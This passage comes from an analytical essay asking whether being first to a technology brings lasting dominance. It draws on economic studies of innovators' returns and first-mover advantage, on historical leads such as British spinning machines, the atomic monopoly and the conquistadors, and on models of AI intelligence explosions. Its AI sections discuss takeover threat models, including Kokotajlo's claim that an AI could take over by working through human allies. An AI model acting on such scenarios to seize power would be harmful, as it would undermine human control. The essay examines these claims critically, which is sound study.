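The economist Edwin Mansfield and his colleagues took the opposite approach and studied innovations one at a time. They compared the yearly return that a firm earned on its investment in an innovation with the return to society as a whole. The social return included customers' savings, and they adjusted it for profits lost on displaced products and for research that led nowhere. Mansfield, in *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation*, gives their results alongside those of two follow-up studies that the National Science Foundation commissioned:

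| Study | Innovations | Median return to the firm | Median return to society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mansfield and colleagues | 17 | 25% | 56% |
| Robert R. Nathan Associates | 20 | 36% | 70% |
| Foster Associates | 20 | 24% | 99% |

On these figures the firm's return was between a quarter and a half of society's, far above Nordhaus's 2.2%. Part of the difference arises because Nordhaus counted only profit above the ordinary return on capital. If investors could have earned 10% elsewhere, the firm in the first row earned an extra 15 percentage points and society an extra 46, so the firm's share was about a third. A rate of return also gives most weight to the early years, when the innovator may have no competitors, and little to what customers save 20 years later. The rest of the difference probably comes from the samples, because Mansfield studied products and processes that firms had paid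 to develop, while Nordhaus's total covers all technical progress.

Mansfield's samples are small, and most of the 17 innovations were routine. In *Microeconomic Policy and Technological Change*, he called all the studies of this kind "very frail reeds on which to base policy conclusions". He also described the one systematic test of what widens the gap between private and social returns. In its roughly 20 cases, the gap tended to be larger for more important innovations and for those that rivals could copy cheaply. The CAT scanner fits that pattern. The economist Manuel Trajtenberg estimated the social return on CAT scanner research at about 270%, yet EMI, which launched the first scanner, didn't last in the business.

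Railways are an older example of such a gap. In a 1960 study of the Union Pacific, which built the eastern part of the first railway across the American West, the economic historian Robert Fogel estimated that the capital spent on building it earned an average of about 12% a year for the railway during the 1870s and about 30% for society, mostly because land near the line became more valuable. The 30% figure depends on how much of that rise the railway caused, since some settlers would otherwise have farmed elsewhere. The railway's return also doesn't show what its promoters made, because they owned the construction company, Crédit Mobilier, and had the railway pay it inflated prices.

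### How fast rivals learn, and how fast they arrive

Other researchers have more directly measured the process that Nordhaus's 20% a year represents. In 1985 Mansfield published a survey of 100 American firms on how quickly technical information reached competitors. On average, rivals knew about a firm's decision to develop a new product or process within 12 to 18 months. They generally knew in detail how a new product or process worked within about a year. The survey relied on firms' reports about their own industries, and it measured when rivals had the information, which may be long before they could copy the product or process.

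A later study of citations, *How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?*, found longer delays. The most common lag in the spread of knowledge between firms was 3.3 years for science and 4.8 years for technology. Citations lag behind the spread itself, because a rival has to build on an idea and publish or patent the result before it can cite anything.

Mansfield and his colleagues also measured the cost of copying, using data on 48 new products from major firms in chemicals, drugs, electronics and machinery. On average, an imitator spent about 65% as much as the innovator and took about 70% as long. But for about half of the products, the imitator spent either less than 40% or more than 90% as much as the innovator, and for one in seven, copying cost at least as much as inventing. In many of those cases, the innovator had built up know-how through experience with related products and had not disclosed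 it in its patents.

Patents gave innovators limited protection. Rivals imitated 60% of the successful patented products within four years. The firms estimated that a patent typically added 11% to the cost of imitation, or about 30% in prescription drugs. For two of the unpatented products, a patent would have made copying easier, because the firm would have had to publish what it was keeping secret. Nobody had yet copied 14 of the 48 products, so Mansfield had to use the innovators' own estimates for those, which is the main weakness of the data.

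These surveys date from around 1980, so they can't show a trend. In *First-Mover Advantage and the Speed of Competitive Entry, 1887-1986*, Agarwal and Gort (2001) measured the time between a product's launch and the arrival of its first competitors for 46 major product innovations. The average fell from almost 33 years around 1900 to 3.4 years for products launched between 1967 and 1986. They attribute most of the fall to knowledge and skills moving more easily between firms, which reduced the first firm's cost advantage, and some to the growth of markets.

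Forty-six products spread over a century leave only a few for each period, so one or two very long monopolies could raise an early average considerably. The 3.4 years also covers only the time before a competitor entered, and the first firm may have stayed ahead for much longer. Google, for example, has dominated search for years despite always having had competitors.

### The first to sell and the first to lead

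For a long time, most research suggested that pioneers stayed ahead. In surveys of American businesses, pioneers had an average market share of about 30%, and almost half were market leaders. But those surveys covered only surviving firms, and 52% of the businesses in the main database described themselves as pioneers.

Golder and Tellis (1993), in *Pioneer Advantage*, went back to magazines and books written when each product was new. They defined the pioneer as the first firm to sell in a product category, whether or not it had invented the product, and they could identify it with confidence in 36 of their 50 categories. The results were much worse for pioneers:

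- 47% had failed, meaning that they no longer sold the product under the original brand.
- The average share was 10%, counting failures as zero, and 19% among the survivors.
- 11% (four firms) still led their market.
- In the 16 categories that began after the Second World War, the median pioneer led for five years.

Most of the pioneers Golder and Tellis found are now forgotten. Ampex was selling video recorders in 1963, 12 years before Betamax. Chux disposable nappies came out 11 years before Pampers, and MITS sold personal computers before Apple. Two-thirds of the pioneers in durable goods failed, compared with 28% in nondurable goods such as food and soap. Golder and Tellis attribute the difference to faster technical change in durables.

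Golder and Tellis chose the categories themselves, which would normally be a serious weakness, but here the bias should favour pioneers because they took some categories from a list of brands with famously stable leads and others because the pioneer was well known. A harder problem is deciding where one category ends and the next begins, since a firm that entered a broad category late can count as the pioneer of a narrower one. They also measured market share and had no data on profit, so a firm that led for five years and then left may have made large profits that their results don't show.

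A less quoted result from the same data gives more support to the idea of a lasting winner. Golder and Tellis also looked at "early leaders", the firms with the largest share when sales began to grow quickly. These firms had entered an average of 13 years after the pioneer (five years in the post-war categories). Only 8% of them failed, their average share was 28%, and 53% still led. The comparison is somewhat unfair to pioneers, since a firm must already have succeeded to count as an early leader. Even so, like the examples of Facebook and Google, it suggests that being ahead when a market takes off matters more than being the first to sell.

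A surviving pioneer's advantage can also fade slowly. *The Impact of Leadtime and Years of Competitive Rivalry* covers 34 kinds of frequently bought consumer goods. The second brand to enter needed more than two decades to erase the pioneer's lead in market share, and a longer head start made the lead bigger.

### What 2.2% of $100 billion is worth

If an innovation creates $100 billion of value, a 2.2% share is $2.2 billion. If one firm gets that whole share and its founders own a quarter of the firm, they make $550 million together. The other $97.8 billion, divided among 100 million customers, comes to $978 each. The public gets more than 40 times as much as the firm, but the innovation makes only the firm's owners rich. At the same share, an innovation worth $10 trillion would bring the firm $220 billion.

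Some innovators may also have kept a much larger share than the average. If 100 innovations were each worth $1 billion, and 98 innovators kept 1% while two kept 61%, the average would still be 2.2%. Innovators' rewards do seem to be uneven in this way. In the post-war categories that Golder and Tellis studied, pioneers led for 12 years on average, but the median was five because a few led for decades. They suggest that firms rush to be first because a small chance of a very large prize can justify the risk.

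For advanced AI, then, the average matters less than whether the two numbers behind it would stay the same. Using the same 9% discount rate as before:

| Share of the saving kept at first | Extra profit lost each year | Share of total value kept |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | 20% | 2.2% |
| 7% | 5% | 4.5% |
| 7% | 0% | 7% |
| 50% | 20% | 16% |
| 50% | 0% | 50% |

A permanent lead alone only triples the innovator's share, because the innovator must still compete with older products and attract customers, which keeps the price down. The share becomes very large only if the firm can also charge most of what the product is worth. Even the share in the first row would be an enormous sum if AI transformed the whole economy.

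Repeating Nordhaus's calculation for AI would take decades of data on profits and productivity, which don't exist yet. The economists Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson made a rougher comparison in 2025. They asked Americans how much money they would need to give up generative AI for a month, and from the answers estimated that it gave American consumers $97 billion of value beyond what they paid in 2024. They compared that with about $7 billion in American revenue from generative AI at OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Google. The companies' revenue was about 7% of the combined total, and any profit would be a smaller share. People's answers to such questions are uncertain, though, and one year early in a technology's life is weak evidence of how the gains will eventually be divided.

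### Value kept and power held

All these studies measure money or market share, not power over other people, which depends on whether those people can refuse, go elsewhere or appeal to a court. Crisco, a cooking fat launched in 1911, is the one case in which Golder and Tellis could clearly credit a lasting lead to being first. It still led its market about 80 years later, but customers could still use butter instead.

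A firm can also have a lot of control while keeping almost none of the value. Microsoft earned nothing from selling Internet Explorer but used it to protect Windows. If a company supplied AI to every bank and hospital in a country at cost, it would earn no extra profit, and Nordhaus's method would put its share of the value at zero. But if its customers had no substitute, the company could influence a government by threatening to switch the service off.

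The averages also come from an economy in which patents expired, employees could take their knowledge to a rival, and courts could order a company to license its inventions. They are therefore poor evidence about an innovator strong enough to prevent imitation or ignore a court. And they leave out technologies that are valuable to the holder mainly for reasons other than market income, such as a weapon that a government keeps for itself.

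## Has a technological lead let one state dominate the rest?

A company can lose its lead when its patents expire or a court breaks it up, but no court could make Britain share its spinning machines or the United States share its atomic bomb. A state can also defend its lead in ways a firm can't, such as banning exports, imprisoning people who take secrets abroad, or attacking a rival before it catches up. But its rivals are also states, with their own spies, armies and tax revenue.

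### Britain's attempt to keep its machines at home

In the 1770s and 1780s British manufacturers had cotton-spinning machines that no other country could match, and Parliament tried to keep the machines and the people who understood them at home. A 1719 law already forbade craftsmen to emigrate to France or other rival countries. According to a book extract from the publisher Grove Atlantic, reliable textbooks and journals hardly existed, so the best way to steal a technique was to bribe a skilled workman to leave his employer.

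John Holker, a Catholic from near Manchester who had supported the exiled Stuart kings, spent several decades collecting samples of British products and tools for the French government and persuading experienced workmen to move to France. ERIH's *On Early Technology Transfer* recounts that Parliament responded with a series of laws against exporting essential tools and machines and against skilled workers travelling abroad.

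People got round the laws easily. Samuel Slater finished his apprenticeship at a Derbyshire cotton mill and sailed for New York in 1789. He had memorised the machines and carried no drawings, so a customs search would have found nothing. By the end of 1790 he had a water-powered spinning mill running in Rhode Island, 19 years after Richard Arkwright opened the first successful one in Derbyshire. A manufacturer near Düsseldorf had already copied Arkwright's machines in the mid-1780s.

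The British were also divided about the policy. Many industrialists opposed it, according to Grace's Guide's *Expatriate British Engineers in the Industrial Revolution*, partly because it shrank the market for their products and partly because it gave other countries a reason to develop their own. *Damming the Flood* (Jeremy, 1977) uses the records of the Board of Trade, which coordinated enforcement, to show that the rules grew more contradictory and harder to enforce over time. Parliament let artisans emigrate freely from 1824 but did not fully lift the ban on exporting machinery until 1843, so for 19 years British mechanics could legally build some machines abroad that they could not legally export.

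Britain still became the leading industrial power. The economic historian Paul Bairoch estimated that its share of world manufacturing rose from about 2% in 1750 to a peak of about 23% in 1880. By 1900 the United States had overtaken it. Britain's share of total world output, including farming and services, was much smaller. Angus Maddison estimated it at about 9% in 1870, less than China's. Both sets of figures are rough reconstructions, but both show that most of the world's production remained in other countries despite Britain's industrial lead.

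The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo draws a different lesson in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019). He thinks Britain failed because a whole economy leaks far more than a single secret project would. He also claims that several times in the past 300 years, the strongest state could have conquered the world as it had been 30 years earlier. His main evidence is that the best fleets of 1850 were obsolete by 1860, when navies had begun building iron-hulled steamships. On this view, other states escaped conquest because no state ever got 30 years ahead of its nearest rivals.

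The naval comparison is reasonable but limited, because sinking a fleet is much easier than governing a continent. A modern warship sent back to 1830 could have blockaded Russia's ports, but the Russian army would still have controlled the interior.

### Four years with the only atomic bomb

The United States tested its first atomic bomb in July 1945, and the Soviet Union tested one in August 1949. For those 49 months, the United States alone had the most destructive weapon yet made, but it did not dominate the Soviet Union.

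One reason is that the United States had very few nuclear bombs. Gartner's *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons* lists 6 for 1945, 11 for 1946, 32 for 1947, 110 for 1948 and 235 for 1949. The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the U.S. Nuclear Stockpile 1945-2013* notes that the US government released official figures for 1946 onwards in 1993. These are lower, at 9, 13, 50 and 170 for 1946 to 1949. Even these counts overstate what the air force could have used at short notice. In the spring of 1947 the United States probably had parts for about seven bombs, none of them assembled. As late as 1948, only about 30 of its bombers could carry a nuclear bomb.

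In May 1949 a committee of American officers under General Hubert Harmon estimated the effect of dropping 133 atomic bombs on 70 Soviet cities. If every bomb hit its target, the attack would kill about 2.7 million people and cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30% to 40%. The committee did not expect this to make the Soviet Union surrender, or to stop its army from overrunning much of Western Europe. The Soviet Union had kept fighting Germany through a war that killed about 27 million of its people.

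Some prominent people wanted to use the US nuclear monopoly while it lasted. The philosopher Bertrand Russell, previously active in anti-war movements, favoured threatening the Soviet Union with war to make it accept international control of atomic weapons. The mathematician John von Neumann, a founder of game theory, supported striking first.

The US government also tried to control nuclear technology through negotiation. In June 1946 its representative Bernard Baruch proposed that an international agency under the United Nations take control of uranium and thorium mining and of nuclear technology. The United States would give up its bombs once the controls were working, and no country could veto the punishment of a state that broke the rules. Stalin could see that the United States and its allies would outvote him, and the plan would have stopped his bomb project while leaving the Americans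 with the knowledge of how to build one. The Soviet Union proposed instead that everyone destroy their bombs first and agree on inspections later. The talks had failed by the end of the year.

Meanwhile, Congress had passed the Atomic Energy Act, which put nuclear technology under government ownership. The American monopoly seems to have done little to make other states obey the United States. Communists took power in Czechoslovakia in February 1948 with Soviet backing, and in June Stalin cut off road and rail access to West Berlin. He lifted the blockade 11 months later, after the Western powers had supplied the city by air. American bombs may have discouraged him from going further, but nobody can observe what he would have done without them.

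It's harder to know whether the United States could have dominated if it had tried. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom suggests that an all-out effort to build bombs, followed by threats or a first strike against any rival's nuclear industry, might have worked. In *Superintelligence 7*, a guide to a chapter of the book, Katja Grace (2014) accepts that the United States might have dominated the world this way, but thinks no small group within the project could easily have done so. American leaders also thought they had more time. In 1949 the CIA considered 1953 the most likely date for a Soviet bomb.

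The American lead in warheads was largest after the nuclear monopoly had ended. In 1955 the United States had more than 2,000 warheads, while the Soviet Union had about 200 and few aircraft that could reach American cities. President Eisenhower still ruled out a preventive war. By 1967, when the American stockpile peaked at 31,255 warheads, the Soviet Union could destroy the United States in retaliation.

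### How large a lead would be decisive?

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom wanted to know whether one AI project could gain what he called a decisive strategic advantage over the others, so he looked at how far ahead the leaders of earlier races had been. He chose six technologies that the United States and the Soviet Union both considered strategically important:

| Technology | First | Second | Lag in months |
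|---|---|---|---|
| Fission bomb | United States, 1945 | Soviet Union, 1949 | 49 |
| Fusion (hydrogen) bomb | United States, 1952 | Soviet Union, 1953 | 36 |
| Satellite launch | Soviet Union, 1957 | United States, 1958 | 4 |
| Human spaceflight | Soviet Union, 1961 | United States, 1961 | 1 |
| Intercontinental missile | United States, 1959 | Soviet Union, 1960 | 4 |
| Missile with several separately aimed warheads | United States, 1970 | Soviet Union, 1975 | 60 |

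The median lag is 20 months, though much depends on what counts as having the technology. The 36-month lag for the hydrogen bomb matches the date of the first true Soviet one, November 1955, rather than the 1953 Soviet test, which used fusion only to boost a smaller bomb. The Soviet Union also flew an intercontinental missile in 1957, more than a year before an American one covered its full range. Bostrom lists the Americans first for these missiles only because he dates them by when they entered service.

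Both sides in these races also spent heavily and spied on each other, which should make the lags shorter than usual. Stealth aircraft took much longer to spread. The American F-117 entered service in 1983 and China's first stealth fighter in 2017. The table also covers only the nearest rival. China was the third country to put a person in space, 42 years after the first two, and most countries have never built any of the six.

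Bostrom argues that how much a lead matters depends on how long the decisive stage of progress takes. If AI went from human level to far beyond it in a few days or weeks, a lead of a few months would be enough, because the leader would finish before anyone else began. If that took decades, several projects would go through it at the same time, and a few months would hardly matter.

Between those extremes, the outcome depends on when progress speeds up. In Bostrom's example, one project is six months ahead of another, and each needs a year to go from human-level AI to strong superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person. People do most of the work for the first nine months, then the AI does most of it and covers the remaining distance in three. When the leader finishes, the follower is only six months in and still three months away from the point where its progress speeds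 up. The six-month lead has become an enormous gap in capability, even though the projects overlapped for half a year. Later models of a lasting AI lead try to settle whether AI progress would speed up like this.

The atomic bomb did not let one state dominate the rest. Building the first bomb did not make the next hundred much easier to build, so a four-year lead produced only a small arsenal. Other leads gave their holders even less power. China kept the secret of silk production for more than two thousand years and earned a great deal from it, but customers could live without silk. British government cryptographers discovered public-key encryption in the early 1970s, a few years before academics published it, but their head start changed very little.

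Bostrom also distinguishes having a decisive advantage from using it. People and governments rarely risk everything for a chance to gain more, they may have moral limits, and they can't be sure that seizing power would go as planned. Conspirators also have to fear one another. If 60 members of a group of 100 can take power and shut out the other 40, then 35 of those 60 can later do the same to the remaining 25. Each member therefore has a reason to leave the existing rules in place. Bostrom thinks a single AI with consistent goals would lack most of these restraints, so he finds American restraint after 1945 less reassuring than it might seem.

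The AI researcher Paul Christiano is more doubtful that a small group would reach that position. In a note for Katja Grace's guide, he writes that new technologies usually spread throughout the world, or in wartime throughout one country or coalition. An inventor gains more by selling a technology widely than by keeping it, and allies share technology to beat a common enemy. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb, partly fits his description. The United States worked on it with Britain and Canada but hid it from the Soviet Union, which was also a wartime ally.

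### Cortés, Pizarro and Albuquerque

In a 2020 essay, Kokotajlo used three sixteenth-century conquests to argue that a small force with a modest advantage can take over a much larger society. He summarised the events from Wikipedia and warned that he was not a historian.

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons. The Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, had more than 200,000 inhabitants, and the empire had several million. Cortés took the emperor hostage and tried to rule through him. After a revolt drove the Spaniards out with heavy losses, he returned in 1521 leading a large alliance and captured the city. In 1532 Francisco Pizarro entered the even larger Inca empire with 168 soldiers. He seized its emperor at a meeting and then ruled through other Inca leaders, although the Spaniards needed another 40 years to put down all resistance. Afonso de Albuquerque,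 usually with about a thousand Portuguese soldiers, captured important ports around the Indian Ocean, sometimes from opponents who had more cannons.

Kokotajlo doesn't think weapons alone explain this. He doubts that 500 local warriors with the same equipment and training could have conquered Mexico. He thinks the Europeans were also better at strategy and diplomacy because they had done similar things before. The Spanish had conquered the Canary Islands, Pizarro could learn from Cortés, and the Portuguese had been building forts along the African coast for decades. He concludes that an AI wouldn't need godlike powers to take over the world, only a similar advantage over its opponents.

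Readers of the essay replied that disease explained much of the conquistadors' success. Smallpox reached Mexico in 1520 with a Spanish force that had come to arrest Cortés. Kokotajlo answered that Cortés had already made much progress by then, that the disease also killed his allies, and that Albuquerque succeeded without any epidemic. The objection is stronger for Peru. An epidemic there, probably smallpox, seems to have killed the previous emperor and his chosen heir several years before Pizarro arrived, and two surviving sons then fought the civil war that Pizarro exploited. In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, Kokotajlo said he had since read some history books and had not changed his overall opinion.

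Local allies are a bigger problem for the argument. By Kokotajlo's own figures, Cortés attacked Tenochtitlan with about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 local warriors, against 80,000 to 300,000 defenders, so the two sides were roughly similar in size. Kokotajlo, commenting on Katja Grace's guide, replied that an AI could also work through human allies, perhaps as an adviser to one side in a war. That is a fair point about method, but it means that Cortés joined and helped to lead a revolt by people who hated Aztec rule, rather than defeating millions of people with 500 men. Surprisingly, the Spaniards ended up ruling their allies too. Disease matters more here, because epidemics killed most of Mexico's population over the following century while settlers kept arriving from Spain.

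The three cases also leave out failed conquests. Kokotajlo says the conquistadors didn't have a long list of failures to set against their successes, but they had quite a few. Pánfilo de Narváez led about 300 men into Florida in 1528, and four of them reached Mexico eight years later. Hernando de Soto landed in Florida in 1539 with more than 600 men and died on the expedition, which ended without a conquest. The Mapuche of southern Chile stayed independent for as long as Spain ruled South America. None of the peoples in these regions had a single emperor whom a small force could kidnap or a tax system it could take over.

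Albuquerque's success was less complete than Kokotajlo says. The Portuguese planned to hold enough ports to shut others out of the trade, and Kokotajlo writes that Albuquerque had completed this plan by 1513. But Albuquerque failed to take Aden, near the entrance to the Red Sea, that same year, and by the middle of the century large quantities of pepper were again reaching Europe through the Red Sea.

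The conquests show that a force can overturn a far larger state without overwhelming technology, but not how often this happens. They also depended on opponents being divided or highly centralised.

### Ding: the best user beats the first inventor

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist, thinks governments pay too much attention to who invents a technology. In *What Previous Industrial Revolutions Can Reveal about the U.S.-China Race for AI* (2022), an interview with Stanford's AI institute (HAI), he argues that countries became economic leaders by spreading general-purpose technologies across many industries. The usual account gives more weight to dominating one new industry, such as cotton or chemicals, and profiting from its exports.

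His clearest case is machine tools, the machines that cut and shape metal parts. Between 1870 and 1914, Britain, France and Germany were more advanced in science than the United States and built very sophisticated tools. But American firms used machine tools in far more industries to make standard parts that fitted any copy of a product, so workers could assemble a sewing machine or a bicycle without filing each piece to fit. Ding credits this method with much of the productivity growth that made the United States the leading economy.

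Ding attributes the difference to training. Britain produced too few mechanical engineers, while Germany produced plenty but they concentrated on theory and had weak links to industry. In the United States, the Morrill Act of 1862 gave land to the states to fund colleges that taught practical subjects, and within a few decades the number of universities grew from fewer than 20 to more than 100, by his count. Professional associations and private institutes then spread methods from one industry to another.

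But the United States also had abundant coal, iron ore and oil, a tariff that protected its manufacturers, and a population that by 1914 was about twice Britain's. The economic historian Gavin Wright found in 1990 that the most distinctive feature of American manufactured exports in this period was their heavy reliance on natural resources. Cheap resources and a huge home market could have made mass production profitable even with fewer engineers. With only three industrial revolutions to compare, and a handful of leading countries in each, it's hard to separate the effect of spreading a technology from the effect of being large and rich in minerals.

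Ding's thesis also concerns economic leadership, which falls far short of domination. The United States had the world's largest economy by the 1880s, but its army was smaller than those of several European states until 1917. The thesis assumes, too, that a follower can obtain the technology. American firms could buy British tools, hire British mechanics and improve on what they learned, but Soviet engineers had to rely on their own work and on spies because the American bomb was not for sale.

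### Industrial countries and the rest

Among the great powers, leads were usually short, and a state with a large one did not always use it. Countries without modern industry fared much worse. According to the historian Daniel Headrick, Europeans and their descendants occupied or controlled about 35% of the world's land in 1800 and 84% in 1914. Steamboats let them travel up rivers, quinine protected them from malaria, and by the end of the nineteenth century machine guns had made some battles very one-sided. At Omdurman in Sudan in 1898, an army under British command killed more than 10,000 people in a morning and lost about 50. Britain then controlled Sudan until 1956.

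Industry wasn't the only cause. The British East India Company won control of Bengal in 1757, before the factory age, after the local ruler's army commander agreed to change sides. Some countries also resisted successfully despite the gap. Ethiopia defeated an Italian invasion in 1896 with rifles and artillery bought from Europeans. Japan, which American warships had forced to open its ports in the 1850s, built its own industry and defeated Russia in 1905. But these were exceptions, and most countries that lost their independence in the nineteenth century did not regain it until after the Second World War.

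Several powers shared this domination, and none ruled the others. Competition limited what each could do to its rivals, but it often made things worse for everyone else, because each government hurried to claim land first. At the Berlin Conference of 1884–85, 14 states agreed on rules for claiming territory on the African coast, and no African ruler took part.

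## Why might advanced AI give a lasting lead to whoever is first?

Those who expect a lasting winner in AI think it differs from earlier technologies because it could itself do the work of extending a lead. An atomic bomb can't help to design a better bomb, and Arkwright's spinning machine couldn't train a mechanic, so people had to do all the work of extending the American and British leads. Rival countries also had people to do such work.

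The argument starts with labour. Earlier machines made workers more productive, but an owner who wanted to double output usually still had to hire more people, who take decades to raise and train. If AI (with robots for manual tasks) can replace workers entirely, the owner can buy chips and robots instead, then use the income from what they produce to buy more.

Running another copy of an AI worker also takes far less compute than training the first. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, estimate that the compute needed to train a frontier model could afterwards run probably hundreds of thousands of copies of it, and that within a few years this could rise to many millions. A company that has trained one good AI engineer could therefore run many more without training each one separately. The advantage would also extend across industries,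 unlike Britain's early lead in cotton, because the same model could work in law, logistics or chip design.

A leader could use copies of its AI to do the research for its next model, and then use that model to build the one after. But if people still have to do even a tenth of the work, the loop may speed up progress much less, because the whole process could be limited by how fast those people work.

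The idea that someone will win an AI race now appears in official policy. The White House's *The Revolution of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) contrasts the past 25 years, when many developing countries grew faster than the richest ones, with the wave of economic change it predicts from generative AI. It also quotes President Trump's promise that America will win the AI race.

### A four-month head start

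Suppose two companies follow the same path of progress, one of them 4 months behind, and neither learns from the other. If capability doubles every 4 months, the leader stays twice as capable as the follower.

Now suppose that progress speeds up as capability rises. A simple formula with this property is

capability = 1/(1 − t/12),

where t is the number of months since a company started. The leader is then (16 − t)/(12 − t) times as capable as the follower, with t counted from the leader's start:

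| Month | Leader | Follower | Ratio | Ratio if both double every 4 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 8 | 3 | 1.5 | 2 | 2 |
| 11 | 12 | 2.4 | 5 | 2 |

As in Bostrom's example of a six-month lead, the delay stays the same while the gap in capability grows. At month 12 the formula gives infinite capability, which is impossible, so physical limits must end this growth at some point. If both companies can reach the same limit, the follower gets there 4 months after the leader and the gap disappears. Accelerating growth alone therefore produces a large lead but not a lasting one. To keep its lead, the leader would have to use those 4 months to do something the follower can't undo, such as buying most of the world's chips or shutting down rival projects.

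The ratio of 5 at month 11 also depends on the follower learning nothing from the leader. If the follower can copy every advance within 2 months, the ratio falls to 3.

In his 2019 essay, Kokotajlo responded to people who expected AI progress to be spread over many projects, with trade, theft and coalitions holding back the front-runner. He thought a 30-year lead was decisive in the industrial era, and reasoned that if AI made progress 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of 0.3 to 3 years would be enough. Technological leads of that length are fairly common.

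Kokotajlo later withdrew a key step of the argument in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (DSA is short for decisive strategic advantage). He had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. Two identical cars that join a motorway three seconds apart move further apart as they accelerate, but they are still three seconds apart. If the leading company makes only 10% of its discoveries itself and takes the other 90% from public research that its rivals can also use, its lead in time shrinks dramatically. Kokotajlo concluded that keeping a 3-year lead through a period of accelerating progress would be almost as hard as stretching a 3-year lead to 30 years in the twentieth century. He still thought that a single corporation doing about 30% of the strategically important research at the start would probably have enough of a lead to gain a DSA.

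### Would AI research speed itself up?

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom described the speed of an AI system's improvement as the effort that goes into improving it, divided by how hard it is to improve further. Once AI supplies the effort, each improvement increases that effort. Improvement then speeds up only if the effort grows faster than the difficulty.

Eth and Davidson tried to settle this with data. They studied a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems find better algorithms and training methods while the stock of chips stays the same. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, describe two other feedback loops, in which AI designs better chips or helps to produce more of them. Those loops depend on factories, so the software explosion could come first.

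Eth and Davidson's example begins with one AI researcher that writes one paper a month. After two papers, the software is twice as efficient, so the same chips can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes 6 papers and the one after that 18, the three doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows down. If they take only 3 and 4.5 papers, the times are 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months, and in theory the whole infinite series of doublings would take 8 months. Progress speeds up only if each doubling takes less than twice as much work as the last.

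They express this as r, the number of times software doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. Progress accelerates if r is above 1 and slows if it is below 1. The research group Epoch AI estimated r at 1.4 for image recognition, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. Its central estimates for other kinds of software ranged from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve a type of logic problem. Eth and Davidson adjusted for improvements that these figures miss and for the fixed number of chips, and estimated r at 0.5 to 2. They think an explosion is fairly likely under those conditions, but are not confident of it.

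That range makes the value of a 4-month lead very uncertain. Suppose the first doubling takes one month. At r = 2, each later doubling takes about 71% as long as the one before, so the whole series of doublings finishes in about three and a half months, before the follower starts. At r = 0.7, each doubling takes about 35% longer than the last. The leader is then nearly 8 times as capable as the follower when the follower starts, but only 2 to 4 times as capable six months later.

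In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden added other unknowns to the model, including how far software is from its limits and how much extra researchers help when they work at the same time.

#### Chips, training runs and slow thinkers

The estimates of r come from years in which researchers had more compute every year. The extra experiments, rather than the extra researchers, may have produced most of the progress. If so, progress would slow sharply once the supply of chips stopped growing. Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms reduce the compute an experiment needs, and that small experiments can stand in for large ones. OpenAI, for instance, predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models that used less than a thousandth of its training compute. But that was a prediction of how a known method would perform at a larger scale, and some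 new methods may only show their value in a large test. Eth and Davidson also concede that researchers may have been making the easiest discoveries at each new scale of compute.

Training time also limits how fast an explosion can go, since a frontier model can take months to train. Eth and Davidson expect this to delay an explosion rather than prevent it. If algorithms became 30 times more efficient, a company could train a model in a third of the time and use the remaining tenfold gain to make it more capable.

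The first AI systems that match human researchers may be very slow. If one needs thousands of seconds to do what an expert does in a second, 10 million copies would do the work of only a few thousand experts. Efficiency would improve, but the leader would not start with millions of extra researchers.

### What the evidence from 2026 shows

By 2026, AI companies were reporting a lot of automation of their own work. In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic said its Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code it added to its software in May, up from low single digits before February 2025. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, it estimated that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, compared with less than 1% in February. OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it had an automated "research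 intern" for well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set research priorities, and according to Help Net Security, more than half of the successful tasks in the 4-to-8-hour range needed human intervention.

These are the companies' own measurements, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. Kirgis and colleagues ran a more independent test in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), giving AI agents questions from two unpublished research projects. The agents did all the engineering, but the original researchers rejected both results. Two cases are too few to settle much, but they suggest judgement was harder for the agents than coding.

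Having AI do a large share of the work also doesn't mean an equally large gain in speed. If coding takes half of a project's time and AI makes it ten times faster, the project takes 55% as long as before. Even instant coding would only double the overall speed.

A better test is whether AI itself is improving faster. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index, and found that the best score rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before. Its September 2026 update put the rise since September 2024 at about 14 points a year. There was no clear sign of further acceleration, even as Claude's share of Anthropic's work grew quickly. AI assistance may have kept progress steady as discoveries became harder to make, and any effect on new models could take months to appear. So far, there is much better evidence that AI does AI research than that each improvement is speeding up the next.

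### Could one country outgrow the rest?

Davidson extends the argument from companies to national economies in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), an essay he calls speculative. A country that outgrew the rest might dominate them without attacking anyone.

Countries that grow at the same steady rate keep the same relative size. But if AI lets an economy turn output into more labour, larger economies may grow faster. Davidson uses the formula

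output = Y0/(1 − k × Y0 × t),

where Y0 is a country's starting output, k is a constant and t is time. Suppose one country starts with twice the output of another. By the time the larger economy has grown tenfold, the smaller one has grown by only 82%, and the ratio between them has risen from 2 to 11.

Trade weakens this result, because countries that trade grow together. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so the other three quarters could form a bloc and outgrow it. A single country would need more than half of world output to outgrow the rest on its own. Davidson thinks AI could raise the United States' share to that level. By his figures, Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and a similar rise would give the United States about 70%. Maddison's estimates show Britain's share only about tripling between 1700 and 1870,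 which on the same reasoning would bring the United States to roughly half. The United States and its allies already produce more than half.

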